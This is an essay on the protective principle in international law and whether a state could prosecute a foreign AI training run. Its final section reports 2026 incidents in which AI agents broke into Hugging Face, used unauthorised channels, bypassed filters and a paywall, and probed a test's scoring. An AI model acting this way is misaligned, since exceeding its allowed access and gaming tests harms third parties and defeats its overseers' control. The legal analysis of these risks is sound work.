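Hong Kong police began offering rewards in July 2023, when they offered HK$1 million (about US$129,000) for each of eight activists. The largest round came two years later. *Persons wanted for suspected contravention of Hong Kong National Security Law*, a Hong Kong government police notice of 25 July 2025, names 19 people connected with the "Hong Kong Parliament", an unofficial legislature set up by exiles. Kapoor (2025), in *Hong Kong places bounty on 19 pro-democracy activists*, counts it as the fourth round. Nine of the 19 had allegedly organised the group's election, and the other ten had stood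 as candidates and taken an oath. The police had already offered HK$1 million each for four of the 19, and they now offered HK$200,000 for each of the other 15.

The notice cites Articles 37 and 38 together without specifying which applies to whom. At least two of the people named appear to be targets of Article 38. Feng Chongyi is a professor of China studies in Sydney, and JURIST's *Hong Kong escalates pressure on overseas activists with passport cancellations, financial bans* (2025) identifies Sasha Gong as an American citizen. A police annex from the Hong Kong government (2025) accuses Feng of joining the election committee and organising the vote with intent to overthrow or undermine China's basic system. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that Feng called the warrants "ridiculous".

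The acts that the Hong Kong police describe are organising a vote, standing in it and swearing an oath. The police also say that this body meant to use unlawful means, and most governments would dislike a body that claimed to replace them. According to Hivos, a development organisation, the election attracted 15,702 votes. Hong Kong has about 7.5 million people. In an annex issued with the previous round of warrants, the Hong Kong government (2024) accused one man of asking foreign countries, in interviews and posts, to impose sanctions. Asking a government to change its foreign policy is a normal part of politics in the democracies where many of these exiles live.

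The warrants can cause harm without an arrest. In August 2025 the Hong Kong government (2025) designated 16 of the 19 as "absconders", a status that lets officials cancel their passports and forbid people in the city to handle their money. In February 2026 a Hong Kong court convicted Kwok Yin-sang under a similar ban for trying to cancel an insurance policy he had taken out for his daughter Anna when she was two. Anna, an activist in the United States, was one of the first eight. Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong* (2026) describes his conviction as the first of a family member for an overseas activist's peaceful advocacy, and IPS Noticias' *Hong Kong* (2026) reports a sentence of eight months. He acted in Hong Kong, so the court needed only territorial jurisdiction. But cancelling the policy was a crime only because the authorities had already pursued his daughter for what she did abroad.

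Commentators often cite the case of Yuen Ching-ting, a student who posted pro-independence messages on social media while in Japan and whom police arrested after she returned. Prosecutors first charged her with inciting secession, and China Daily (2023) presented the case as the first use of the law's extraterritorial provisions. The court sentenced her to two months in prison for sedition. She was a citizen of Hong Kong, so the government could rely on her nationality, and her lawyer did not pursue the question of jurisdiction. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether Hong Kong may try a foreigner, and no reported trial seems to have tested Article 38 on someone with no ties to the city.

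Yuen's case shows how little danger a court may require. According to Resar, the judge accepted that the posts could have only a minimal impact, since she had few followers. He still refused a lighter sentence because the posts might "subtly incite" people who could turn to separatism later.

Article 38 is less unusual than the offences it applies to abroad. A similar clause that covered only espionage would attract little criticism. An AI statute could likewise contain a standard clause about foreigners overseas, and an adviser would learn more from how the statute defined the offence and what the defendants had actually done than from that clause.

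### American sanctions and antiterrorism law

Democracies have stretched the principle too, and not only in the drug cases. Lo suggests in *China's long arm of the law falls far short of the US* that Article 38 may be seen as a reply to Western governments, which had applied their own laws abroad for years. This is an opinion column, but American sanctions give its argument some support.

Ordinary, or "primary", sanctions forbid a government's own citizens and companies to deal with a target such as Iran. Secondary sanctions penalise foreigners who deal with it, even if their own governments allow the trade. The United States has defended such measures under the protective principle. In 2016 it arrested a Turkish national on holiday in Florida over business with Iran that, by Resar's account, he had conducted in Turkey and in accordance with Turkish law. (In cases of this kind, prosecutors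 often also point to payments through American banks, which is a territorial argument.)

Jeffrey Meyer, a law professor who later became a federal judge, wrote in 2009 that the American government was "prone to exaggerated claims" about when the protective principle could justify secondary sanctions. He meant sanctions that respond to distant human rights abuses or undemocratic conduct that have no real prospect of endangering anyone in the United States. European governments have called some secondary sanctions illegal.

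The sanctions cases resemble an AI claim more closely than Article 38 does, because they concern lawful business by people who wish the United States no harm. The cases also depend on a long chain of causes. A trader's deal brings Iran money, the money may support a weapons programme or an armed group, and that may one day endanger Americans. The chain from a training run to a catastrophe could be shorter, since the model itself would do the damage. But a government used to arguing that foreign commerce threatens it indirectly could easily say the same of a foreign AI company's profits.

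American law against "material support" for terrorism instead stretches the offence. Few people would object to punishing someone who sends money to a group that plans to attack the United States. Resar cites Noah Bialostozky, a United Nations lawyer, who observes that the law also covers teaching a listed group to settle disputes peacefully under international law or to petition the United Nations for relief. The Security Council has called on states to criminalise the funding of terrorists within their territory, but in Bialostozky's view its resolution does not on its own authorise them to do so abroad. The American statute began with a grave and genuine threat but grew to include help that may have nothing to do with violence, and a law against assisting dangerous AI training could expand in a similar way.

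### Why the principle stretches so easily

Resar blames the stretching of the principle partly on the vagueness of the protected interests, which governments have greatly widened in recent years. China's policy of "comprehensive national security" covers "cultural security" and "polar security". Resar counts at least twelve Chinese statutes that apply abroad on a protective basis, most of them passed since 2019. One is the Securities Law, which officials defend by saying that dealings in foreign markets could "disrupt the market order" in China. Under Russia's criminal code, practically any interest that Russian criminal law protects can be grounds for prosecuting foreigners. Thailand has prosecuted foreigners, including Americans, for insulting its monarchy from their own countries.

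Officials can also interpret the protected interest too broadly in domestic cases. According to a Human Rights Watch statement in the Hong Kong Herald, the Hong Kong government gave the city's leader power in June 2026 to designate any criminal act a national security case. If so, whether a case counts as one depends more on one official's decision than on what the accused did.

When a state can judge its own interests, a foreign government that thinks the alleged threat is absurd has no legal standard to appeal to. Article 65 of the National Security Law gives the power to interpret the law to the Standing Committee, the same body that passed it, as an annotated text by the Hong Kong Department of Justice explains. Chinese scholars argue that every state may decide which of its interests are vital, and that the principle applies even when the government where the conduct takes place approves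 of it. They have a reasonable point, because no country would let a rival decide what threatens it.

Without an effects requirement, the defendant also cannot win by showing that the conduct caused no harm. This causes few problems in the classic cases, because the offence is narrow. A court can decide whether a banknote was forged without asking how much the state suffered. "Subversion" is not as clearly defined, and "dangerous training" might not be either.

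A government could abuse an AI statute by naming a legitimate interest and exaggerating the probability of harm. Nearly everyone agrees that mass death and the collapse of government threaten a state, so it would not have to invent a strange interest like racial purity. Events would seldom disprove its claim. If a training run ended without harm, the government could say that everyone had been lucky, or that the prosecution had made the developer more careful. The willingness of courts to act on potential harm gives a sincere government its best argument, but it would help an insincere one just as much.

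### How a government could misuse a claim about AI

No government seems to have brought such a claim, so the signs of abuse have to come from the cases above and from a government's possible motives. It might, for example, want to suppress a commercial rival, protect a military lead or punish researchers who publish their work.

Suppose the claimant state's largest developer trains its models with 5 × 10^26 operations and plans no larger run for a year, while a foreign competitor is about to begin a run of 10^27. A criminal ban on all runs above 6 × 10^26 would sound neutral but would stop only the competitor. Officials might still have chosen the threshold in good faith if tests showed that models became dangerous at about that size. An adviser should therefore ask how they chose it, and watch whether they raise it when the domestic company is ready to exceed it. If they do so without new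 evidence that larger runs are safe, the original ban was probably meant to hold back the competitor.

Governments already cite national security to justify technical thresholds of this sort. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* reports that China's commerce ministry has proposed restricting or banning exports of 40 technologies on security grounds. The proposal could restrict exports of AI models with two trillion or more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It concerns exports from China, so it does not need to rely on the protective principle, and the security concern may be sincere. But a state could easily write a similar threshold into a ban on training AI models abroad.

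The clearest sign of abuse would be an exemption for the claimant state's own developers. The exemption might be written into the statute, or the government might grant every domestic licence application and refuse every foreign one. A defender could answer that the government can inspect a data centre at home and shut it down in an emergency, but has no such control abroad. That is a fair reason to examine foreign training runs more closely, but it does not justify refusing a foreign developer who accepts the same inspections and emergency controls, since the government would have trouble saying what threat remained.

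An exemption for a state's own military laboratories is harder to judge, because whether it makes sense depends on the danger that the government alleges. If officials fear that a model will escape its developers' control, they should worry about their own army's models as well, since the owner's nationality hardly matters. If they fear that a foreign government will use the model as a weapon, it makes sense to worry only about that government's models. But states have always built weapons that frighten their rivals, and the rivals have generally responded with deterrence and arms control treaties rather than by prosecuting the engineers. A claim of jurisdiction that is really about the balance of power would make ordinary military competition a crime, and the host state could bring the same charge in return.

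A government could reasonably consider releasing a model's weights (the finished parameters) more dangerous than training it, because nobody can recall the model once anyone can download it. Publishing detailed instructions for creating a dangerous capability might also justify some restriction. But an offence of "assisting" dangerous training could cover a mathematician who published a more efficient algorithm, or a safety researcher who described how a model had deceived its testers. Prosecutions of people who had embarrassed the claimant's companies or criticised its policy would closely resemble the Hong Kong warrants. They would also conflict with the Harvard draft's exception for liberties that local law guarantees, since many countries guarantee freedom of expression.

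Officials' conduct during the case could also suggest abuse, for example if they announced charges just before a competitor's product launch, or kept all their evidence secret when they could safely show some of it to neutral experts. Their terms for dropping the charges may be the most informative evidence. A government that fears a catastrophe should want the developer to stop the run or make it safe. If it would accept lower tariffs instead, the danger was probably not its main concern. In December 2018, President Trump said that he might intervene in the American case against the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou if it would help a trade deal with China. A demand for a copy of the model would be even harder to reconcile with a fear of catastrophe, since two governments would then have access to a system that the prosecuting government says is catastrophically dangerous.

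None of these signs is conclusive by itself. Any country with an AI industry gains when a foreign competitor stops, so the fact that a claimant benefits proves very little. Governments also act from several motives, and a jealous government can be right about the danger. The host state earns money from the developer, so it has a strong reason to call an honest warning a pretext.

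## Choosing a test for the limits of the principle

A government's motives are hard to prove, so lawyers have looked for limits on the protective principle that don't depend on motive. They have proposed several tests, which require different evidence and sometimes give opposite answers about the same case. Governments have not adopted any of them as a binding rule.

Resar quotes the Restatement (Fourth) for "general agreement" on the classic offences, such as espionage and counterfeiting, but governments have no agreed way to measure a genuine connection beyond those. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, regrets that the American drafters did not define the term further. He asks, for example, whether a payment between foreigners gives the United States a genuine connection just because it clears in dollars through an American bank. That question concerns territory,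 the most familiar basis of jurisdiction. A connection through security is even harder to measure, and the rival tests are attempts to measure it.

### A short list of interests

The 1935 draft treaty by Harvard Research limits the principle by listing the interests it protects. Article 7 covers crimes against a state's "security, territorial integrity or political independence". Article 8 covers forgery of the state's seals, currency, instruments of credit, stamps, passports and public documents.

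A lawyer using the draft would first match the crime to something on this list. If the crime falls under Article 7, the lawyer would then check whether the law of the place where the accused acted guaranteed them a liberty to do what they did. If it did, the state has no jurisdiction. Article 8 contains no such exception, presumably because no country guarantees a liberty to forge passports. Under Article 14, a state also may not punish a foreigner for something the local law *required*.

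The Nazi conviction for endangering "racial purity" fails at the matching stage, unless a court accepts that racial purity is part of security. The case of the American who broadcast for Radio Free Europe is closer, because Czechoslovakia could have called his broadcasts a threat to its security. The exception would still protect him if he spoke from a country whose constitution guaranteed free speech. It would not protect a spy, because countries do not guarantee a liberty to spy.

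The Harvard scholars built the list from national laws, looking for their "greatest common denominator". Nearly every country except the United States and Britain had a general law of this kind, though the wording varied. Article 7 of the French code, in a translation published by the United Nations, covers little more than crimes against the security of the state and the counterfeiting of its seal, money and banknotes. Guatemala's code protected the country's "tranquillity", and Colombia's extended to acts meant to cause "any other damage to the interests of the country". But countries punished much the same particular crimes, and the draft included only those.

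A list like this is predictable because a foreigner can read it in advance. Article 18 of the draft also sent disputes to arbitration or an international court, so a government would not have made the final decision about what threatened its security. That may have been the draft's best safeguard, but it depended on a treaty that never came into force.

Resar objects that a fixed list gives no guidance when a new kind of threat appears. This is only partly fair, because "security" is broad enough to cover threats that nobody had imagined in 1935. A stronger objection is that Article 7 provides no way to judge whether a threat is real once a government has called it a security matter.

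She also criticises the exception for guaranteed liberties. It protects speech well, but few countries have reason to guarantee a liberty to breach a foreign "data security" or "biosafety" law. Their legislatures would have to monitor foreign criminal codes and pass blocking statutes to protect their residents.

The exception does not seem to have become law. Section 412 of the Restatement (Fourth) omits it, as do resolutions that the Institute of International Law, a learned society, adopted in 1883 and 1931. In fact, under the 1883 resolution, a state could punish an attack on its existence from abroad only if the criminal law of the place where it was committed did not cover it. A Texas court had reasoned similarly the year before, in *Hanks v. The State*. It upheld the conviction of a man who had forged titles to Texas land while in Louisiana, because Louisiana would have had "no interest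 in punishing" the forgery.

A host government can therefore cite the exception as a sensible principle but not as a rule. The exception is most persuasive for speech, which human rights treaties protect separately. It is much less persuasive for physically dangerous conduct, because a country could defeat its neighbours' claims to jurisdiction simply by guaranteeing its residents the liberty to endanger people in those countries.

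### Borrowing from self-defence and necessity

Noah Bialostozky proposed a stricter approach in *Extraterritoriality and National Security* (2014). According to Resar, Bialostozky would treat protective jurisdiction as unlawful unless the state faces a grave and imminent threat and responds proportionately. A lawyer applying this test would ask how much harm the conduct could do, how soon, and whether the prosecution goes further than the danger justifies. Prosecuting a plot to kill a minister next month would pass the test, but prosecuting someone for insulting the Thai king from abroad would not.

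This test is attractive because it makes a government produce evidence about the danger. The government would have to explain what the accused might bring about, rather than just call something "subversion". Bialostozky also argues that a stricter rule would protect the citizens of weaker countries, whose governments may struggle to refuse a powerful state's extradition request.

He draws on two existing doctrines, self-defence and the state of necessity. Self-defence is a poor fit for most claims under the protective principle, because it requires an armed attack. Buchan argues that it can cover measures that do not involve force, but even these must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report them to the Security Council. *Modern Self-Defense*, by Aragón Cardiel, Davis and Macherel, describes the conventional view that non-military threats are not armed attacks. On that view,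 the doctrine would not cover a forger or a spy.

Necessity does not require an attack. It is a plea that a state can make when it has broken an international obligation, and Article 25 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out its conditions:

- The state's conduct must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril".
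- The conduct must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
- The obligation must not itself rule out the plea.
- The state must not have contributed to the situation.

The International Law Commission wrote these articles. Its commentary in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) describes them as a mixture of codification, which restates existing law, and "progressive development", which is meant to improve it. The General Assembly took note of the articles but did not make them a treaty. Necessity has a stronger legal basis, because the International Court of Justice had already accepted it as customary law in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997).

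A successful plea excuses a breach only while the danger lasts, and the state may still owe compensation. Bialostozky's proposal would therefore turn the protective principle from a right into an excuse that a government would have to establish for each prosecution.

### The dams on the Danube

*Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* matters here because the danger in that case was uncertain and mostly distant. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on its part, fearing damage to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water. It later argued that a state of necessity excused it from the treaty.

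The Court accepted that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest and said that "peril" means a risk rather than damage that has already happened. But a state must establish the peril at the time it acts, and mere apprehension is not enough. "Imminent" means much more than possible. The Court added that a long-term peril can still be imminent if its arrival, "however far off it might be, is not thereby any less certain and inevitable".

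Hungary lost. The judges found that the dangers had been uncertain in 1989 and that Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways, such as by treating river water to supply Budapest. They also found that Hungary had helped to bring the situation about.

Under this reasoning, a dam that is certain to ruin a city's water in thirty years could count as an imminent peril, while one with a small chance of ruining it next year might not. A lawyer defending a claim about an unlikely but terrible event would stress that the Court defined peril as risk. The opposing lawyer would quote "certain and inevitable", and would have the stronger argument if the danger were distant. Taken literally, though, those words exclude nearly every long-term risk, because a risk may not happen. The Court did not say what probability would be enough.

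### What a strict danger test leaves out

Applying these conditions to the protective principle would rule out much of its accepted use. Governments have long prosecuted people for forging banknotes and lying to consuls, though a single forged note or lie puts no state in grave and imminent peril. Supporters could apply the strict test only to new or disputed uses, but they would then need another way to decide which uses are established.

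Resar mainly objects that governments can stretch "grave" and "imminent" as easily as "essential". They have already stretched the idea of an imminent attack to justify military action against terrorists. Necessity has a bad history too. In August 1914 the German chancellor defended the invasion of Belgium by declaring that necessity knows no law. Resar notes that Chinese officials have also compared their laws on conduct abroad with self-defence.

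She also argues that these concepts belong to armed conflict and would bring wartime thinking into ordinary law. This is a reasonable objection to self-defence, but it hardly applies to necessity. Hungary's dispute was over gravel, wells and river water, with a country it was at peace with, and the Court had no difficulty asking whether the danger was real.

### Resar's two links

Under Resar's own test, a claim of jurisdiction requires both a link between the act and the state's essential interests and a link between the person and the state.

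To establish the link between the act and the state, a lawyer first checks whether many other countries criminalize the same conduct and apply the ban to foreigners abroad. The lawyer has to compare definitions, because two laws against "espionage" may cover very different things. Terrorism and attacks on officials easily meet this test. Acts such as political speech are at the other extreme, since few states punish them in this way and some expressly protect them.

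If no common practice exists, Resar would presume that the state lacks jurisdiction. She reasons that other states would probably have legislated too if the conduct endangered them. A foreign law also intrudes less when it matches the law people already live under.

The obvious difficulty is a new threat, against which nobody has legislated yet. Resar allows a government to defend its law in such a case by one of three substitutes for state practice:

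- **Multilateral process.** The government makes and enforces the law openly and takes account of other states' views.
- **Close analogy.** The new threat closely resembles one that states already punish abroad, as a cyberattack might resemble terrorism.
- **Territorial effects.** The conduct has effects inside the state that tie it to an essential interest.

Controls on nuclear smuggling suggest how a multilateral process could help. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction to private groups. Colangelo's *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction over Dual Use Nuclear Commodity Smuggling and International Law* examines when a state could prosecute foreigners for smuggling goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. His main concern is "geographic legality", the unfairness of punishing people under a law they could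 not have expected to apply where they were. A rule that every government must put into its own law reduces that unfairness, because smugglers can expect a ban wherever they work.

The substitutes vary in strength. Consultation shows that a government is willing to listen, but the government could still ignore everyone it consults. An analogy depends on which features the lawyer selects. Effects inside the state are the best evidence, but if they are substantial, the conduct usually falls under the effects doctrine anyway.

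### The debt to trade law

Resar adapted the link between act and interest from the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members may restrict trade to protect their essential security. In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine challenged Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russian territory. Russia replied that only it could judge what its security required.

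The panel disagreed. It decided for itself whether there was an emergency in international relations, which the exception required. It left Russia largely free to define its own security interests, provided it did so in good faith, and then asked whether the restrictions were at least a plausible way to protect them. It found that they were, so Russia won.

Resar draws on this report and related disputes for the idea of examining a law's content and structure to see whether it really serves the interest behind it. A measure fails if it is "remote from, or unrelated to" that interest. Her use of state practice comes from an older dispute, in which Austria justified its restrictions on penicillin imports on defence grounds. A panel recommended that Austria remove the restrictions, partly because other countries managed without them.

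Trade law therefore supports the view that outsiders may review a government's claims about its security. It does not support a review as strict as Resar's, since the panel in the Russian case required only plausibility and did not presume that an unusual measure was unlawful. The United States, one of the countries that have used the protective principle most, rejects even that lighter review.

People can also disagree when they apply a means-and-ends test to the same law. The American "foreign direct product" rules restrict certain goods made abroad with American technology, even in sales between foreigners. Some scholars think security concerns can in principle justify these rules, though they would like better evidence from the American government. *Out of Control* argues that the rules, especially with the "Affiliates Rule", are becoming too broad to work as a security tool and are turning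 into a source of economic leverage.

### The link between the person and the state

Even if an act is dangerous in general, it may not concern the state that wants to punish it. Resar's example is someone who counterfeits French currency in Spain. France and Spain can both prosecute, but Germany cannot, because the forger has done nothing to connect himself with Germany.

A person would have a strong link to a country if they lived there, owned property or did substantial business there, or served in its army. Resar relies on two treason cases from 1946 in which the accused had ties of this sort. In *Rex v. Neumann*, a South African court tried a German national who had lived permanently in South Africa and taken an oath when he joined its army. In *Joyce v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, a British court tried an American who had obtained a British passport by fraud. She also relies on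 *Nottebohm* (1955), in which the International Court of Justice looked at a man's home, work and family to decide where he really belonged.

These cases give limited support to a rule about people with no ties to the state. Neumann and Joyce each owed a kind of allegiance to the state that tried them, so the basis for jurisdiction was close to nationality. *Nottebohm* was about whether Liechtenstein could bring a claim on behalf of a man it had made a citizen, not about criminal law.

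Resar is also inconsistent about how strong the link must be. In her introduction she describes it as "a thick and continuing relationship". Later she accepts substantial and foreseeable effects as a minimum, and treats an act aimed at a particular state as enough. The weaker version must be right, because she agrees that a country may prosecute spies who steal its secrets, and many of them have no previous tie to that country.

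### Spies and personal data

Resar applies her test to two Chinese laws. Most countries punish espionage and limit the offence to spying on themselves, so an ordinary espionage law satisfies both links. China's Counterespionage Law, amended in 2023, goes further and covers obtaining documents or data merely "related to national security", including by purchase and whether or not they are secret. Resar finds no widespread practice of punishing people for buying such documents when they are unclassified, so this part of the law fails the test.

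Her conclusion is plausible, but she supports it with a short comparison of laws in north-east Asia. Someone using the test in a real dispute would have to examine many more countries. She also cites the arrest of Kai Li, an American businessman, as a sign of how aggressively China will enforce the law. But Chinese police arrested him in 2016, seven years before the amendment, so his case shows how they treated espionage under earlier law.

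The other law protects personal information. Resar cites United Nations figures showing that about 71 percent of countries have such laws. The American government has linked bulk personal data to espionage, and Resar concludes that data laws meet the requirement of a link between act and interest. Whether they meet the requirement of a link with the person depends on what the foreign company does. A company that sells services to people in China or analyses their behaviour has a link with China, but one that only holds their data as an intermediary does not. The European Union's data law draws a similar line, since it applies to foreign companies that intend to offer goods or services to people in the EU.

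This example is weaker than the one about spies. The 71 percent figure is the share of countries with data laws, but the test depends on how many countries apply those laws to foreigners abroad. European legislators acted mainly to protect privacy, so their law is poor evidence that states consider data essential to their security. The rules about selling services look more like territorial jurisdiction than protection of the state.

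The two examples show that the test can reject part of a law and keep the rest. The Harvard list would probably allow the whole espionage law to apply in any country that had not guaranteed a liberty to buy such papers.

### Reasonableness and the other state's interests

The tests so far focus on the threatened state, while Section 403 of the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* focuses equally on the state where the conduct takes place. Under Section 403, a government that has a basis for jurisdiction still may not exercise it when doing so would be unreasonable.

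The section lists eight factors. Several concern the regulating state's link to the conduct and the people involved. Others concern how important the regulation is, how many other states regulate the same thing, and whether it would upset people's justified expectations. The last two are another state's interest in regulating the activity and the likelihood that the two states' laws would conflict. If both states could reasonably regulate but their laws conflict, a state should defer when the other's interest is "clearly greater".

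American courts developed this balancing in competition cases. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court considered British reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers, whose agreements had allegedly harmed the American market. British competition law already covered them. The majority saw no conflict between the two countries' laws and applied American law. Justice Scalia objected that the majority had given too little weight to Britain's interests. Under section 403, a court would have weighed the existing British rules and the reinsurers' expectations against the harm to American customers.

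The factors have no weights, so two honest judges can reach opposite results. National judges may also favor their own country's interests. But the test makes lawyers write down what the other country stands to lose, more directly than any of the other tests does.

In 1987 the American Law Institute presented reasonableness as a rule of customary international law. By 2018 it had changed its position, and section 405 of the Restatement (Fourth) treats reasonableness as a way for American courts to interpret American statutes. The Restatement (Fourth) concludes that state practice does not support a duty to balance interests case by case. Ryngaert agrees that custom contains no such rule. He found only two decisions that supported one, a German decision from 1982 and an American one from 2004, and the European Court of Justice had declined to balance interests in 1988.

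But Ryngaert thinks the drafters went too far in the other direction. If reasonableness is only a matter of American law, an American court may call interference with another country reasonable because it serves a legitimate American interest. He argues that a duty to consider everyone's interests could still follow from general principles of international law, such as non-intervention, proportionality and the ban on abuse of rights. The argument is respectable, but a government that lost under it could fairly reply that no international court has adopted it.

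### Laws made by someone else's voters

In *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, Criddle raises a more basic objection. International law gives every people a right to self-determination, including the right to choose the laws of its own territory. Colonial powers denied that right when they imposed their laws on people who had no part in making them. In his view, a state does the same on a smaller scale when it applies its criminal law to foreigners in their own countries who have never accepted the rule.

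He allows some exceptions. A state may regulate its own nationals abroad if it gives them full political rights. It may also enforce norms that the foreign people has already accepted, for example in a treaty or in customary law. A prosecution for forging money could therefore rest on the counterfeiting convention of 1929 if the forger's country had joined it. Espionage is harder to fit into this account, because a country that sends spies abroad has hardly accepted its target's espionage law, yet almost nobody disputes the target's right to prosecute the spies.

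The best reply is that people exposed to a danger from abroad had no say in it either. Suppose a country licenses a badly built reactor near its border. Its voters chose the government that accepted the risk, and they will use the electricity. The people across the border would suffer just as much from an accident, but they cannot vote there. If self-determination means control over the conditions of one's own life, both peoples can appeal to it.

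The Harvard scholars anticipated part of this reply. They said the protective principle would be "indispensable" until states recognised an obligation to give foreign interests a well-defined minimum of protection. On that view, the more seriously a host government takes foreigners' safety, the stronger its claim to be left alone.

The reply still does not show that the threatened state should write the rule. People in danger have good reason to demand protection, but they might get it through negotiation, a treaty or a claim for damages. Criddle argues that states usually have other effective options, and that they tend to legislate for foreigners after failing to win international support for their policy. That failure may mean that the policy is bad, but it may also mean that other countries profit from the danger or underestimate it. The reply is therefore most convincing when the danger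 is well proven and the host state has refused to discuss it.

### Putting the tests together

The following table applies the tests to three people who act abroad: someone who forges a state's banknotes, someone who criticises that state's government on the radio from a country that guarantees free speech, and someone who buys unclassified papers about the state's security. The results are inferences, since no court has applied all the tests to one set of facts.

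| Test | Forger | Broadcaster | Buyer of papers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard draft | Allowed | Barred | Probably allowed, unless local law guarantees the liberty | Draft treaty, never in force |
| Bialostozky | Probably barred | Barred | Barred without proof of grave danger | Scholar's proposal, though necessity itself is customary law |
| Resar | Allowed | Barred | Barred | Scholar's proposal |
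| Reasonableness | Probably allowed | Probably barred | Unclear | Disputed as international law |
| Criddle | Allowed if the forger's country has accepted the norm | Barred | Probably barred | Scholar's proposal, based on a settled right |

All five tests bar or probably bar the prosecution of the broadcaster, so an adviser can reject that kind of claim without choosing between them. The tests give different results for the buyer of papers, because the Harvard list includes no measure of danger and the others each measure something different.

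Resar's test is the best place to start for a new threat, since it is the only one that covers cases where state practice does not yet exist. But a government could satisfy her substitutes for state practice without showing that the danger is large or likely. An adviser could therefore use Resar's two links to decide whether the conduct concerns the state, and then use the conditions for necessity to ask whether the peril is grave, how well the state can prove it, and whether anything less than prosecution would work. The claim should fail under the Harvard exception if the prosecution would punish expression that the host country guarantees. The adviser would then use the reasonableness factors to consider the host's interests, including its people's right to make their own laws.

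No rule of international law requires this combination, and a claim that failed part of it might still be lawful. But a government that met all of it would be much harder to accuse of inventing a pretext. It would also have to establish the peril at the time it acts, as Hungary failed to do in 1989. That is likely to be the most difficult condition to meet for a danger that has never materialised.

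## Showing that a foreign training run threatens a state

A government that wants to prosecute the managers of a foreign training run has to prove that the model would pose a danger once finished. It also has to specify the danger. The model might escape its developer's control, be stolen, be misused after release, or let the host state dominate its rivals. These threats require different evidence, and different people would be to blame for them.

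### Escape, misuse and dominance

A claim about escape fits the protective principle best. A model escapes control when it acts in ways its developer did not intend and cannot stop. This could happen during training, before anyone decides whether to release the model, so no one else's choice would come between the developer's conduct and the damage. Theft is harder to blame on the developer, because the thief also makes a choice. Prosecutors would have to show that the developer guarded the model so badly that it should have expected a theft.

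Misuse is further removed from training because the developer must first release the model or sell access to it, and an attacker must then get past its safeguards and carry out a successful attack. *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a warning from Australia's cybersecurity agency that foreign governments are using AI to hack computer networks. The agency issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, up 80 percent, but that figure does not show how many attacks depended on a frontier model.

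The attackers are the obvious people to charge in such cases, and existing hacking and sabotage laws already cover them. Defenders use AI too, and Cyber Daily reports that security agencies consider it vital for protecting networks as well as a cause of the threat. A government worried only about misuse would usually have better reason to regulate a model's release than to ban its training.

States have not treated ordinary military competition as a crime, even when one state sincerely fears another's dominance. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes advanced AI as having crossed a threshold from commercial software to something people view as a strategic national asset. A state whose rival could enter its networks at will would lose some of its independence, but that is still ordinary military competition. The International Court of Justice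 held in *Nicaragua* (1986) that international law does not limit a sovereign state's armaments unless that state has accepted a limit.

The protective principle has long covered spying, but it seems never to have covered the ordinary work of a rival's arms industry. Economic dominance is an even weaker ground, since losing customers to a better product is just competition. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals, and an indictment would be an easy way to do that. An adviser should leave economic dominance out of the claim, and should distrust the claim if little remains.

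### Agents that broke out during testing and training

Most of the public evidence about escape comes from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. In 2026, it admitted to several intrusions by its agents, which are models that can use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks. The most serious was in July, when agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed data. The agents then moved through the company's internal systems, taking tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

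OpenAI attributes the breach mainly to an unreleased research model that it was testing on cybersecurity tasks with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. METR, an independent organisation that investigated the breach in August 2026, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

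This is good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of a capable model before releasing it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A prosecutor could use those signs to argue that managers should have known of the risk. But missing a warning suggests carelessness, which is less culpable than knowingly endangering people.

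The agents also had no political purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers that would help them pass a hacking test, while METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. On either account, they were trying to do well on the test, and the main victim was a private company.

Two smaller incidents matter because they happened in training. The Press Trust of India reported in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on the internet addresses it could look up and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work that gave tools to its most capable models. A month later, Townhall's *This Rogue AI Agent Helped Itself to Georgia’s Election Data* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had bypassed a paywall during a training run to collect vote counts from the US state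 of Georgia. Claude did not reach the voter registration system or change any votes.

Both incidents did little harm, but they make it harder for developers to argue that training is only preparation and cannot hurt anyone before release. Modern training often gives a model real tasks and tools and reinforces whatever succeeds. If the training environment is connected to the outside world, the model can affect other people's computers during the run.

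OpenAI also said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level on the company's own scale. It began releasing the model two days later and said that only a small group of testers would have its full cyber capabilities. A court would probably give this admission more weight than a foreign government's accusation, although a sceptic could reply that a frightening label also advertises the product's power. The label describes what the model can do and is only weak evidence of how likely anyone is to die as a result.

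Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests it did not reliably stay within the scope of its task or ask for authorisation. The claimant state could argue that a training run had produced a model its own makers did not trust. The developer could respond that it had tested the model, found the problem and held it back, as a careful company should.

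### The Medicare portal
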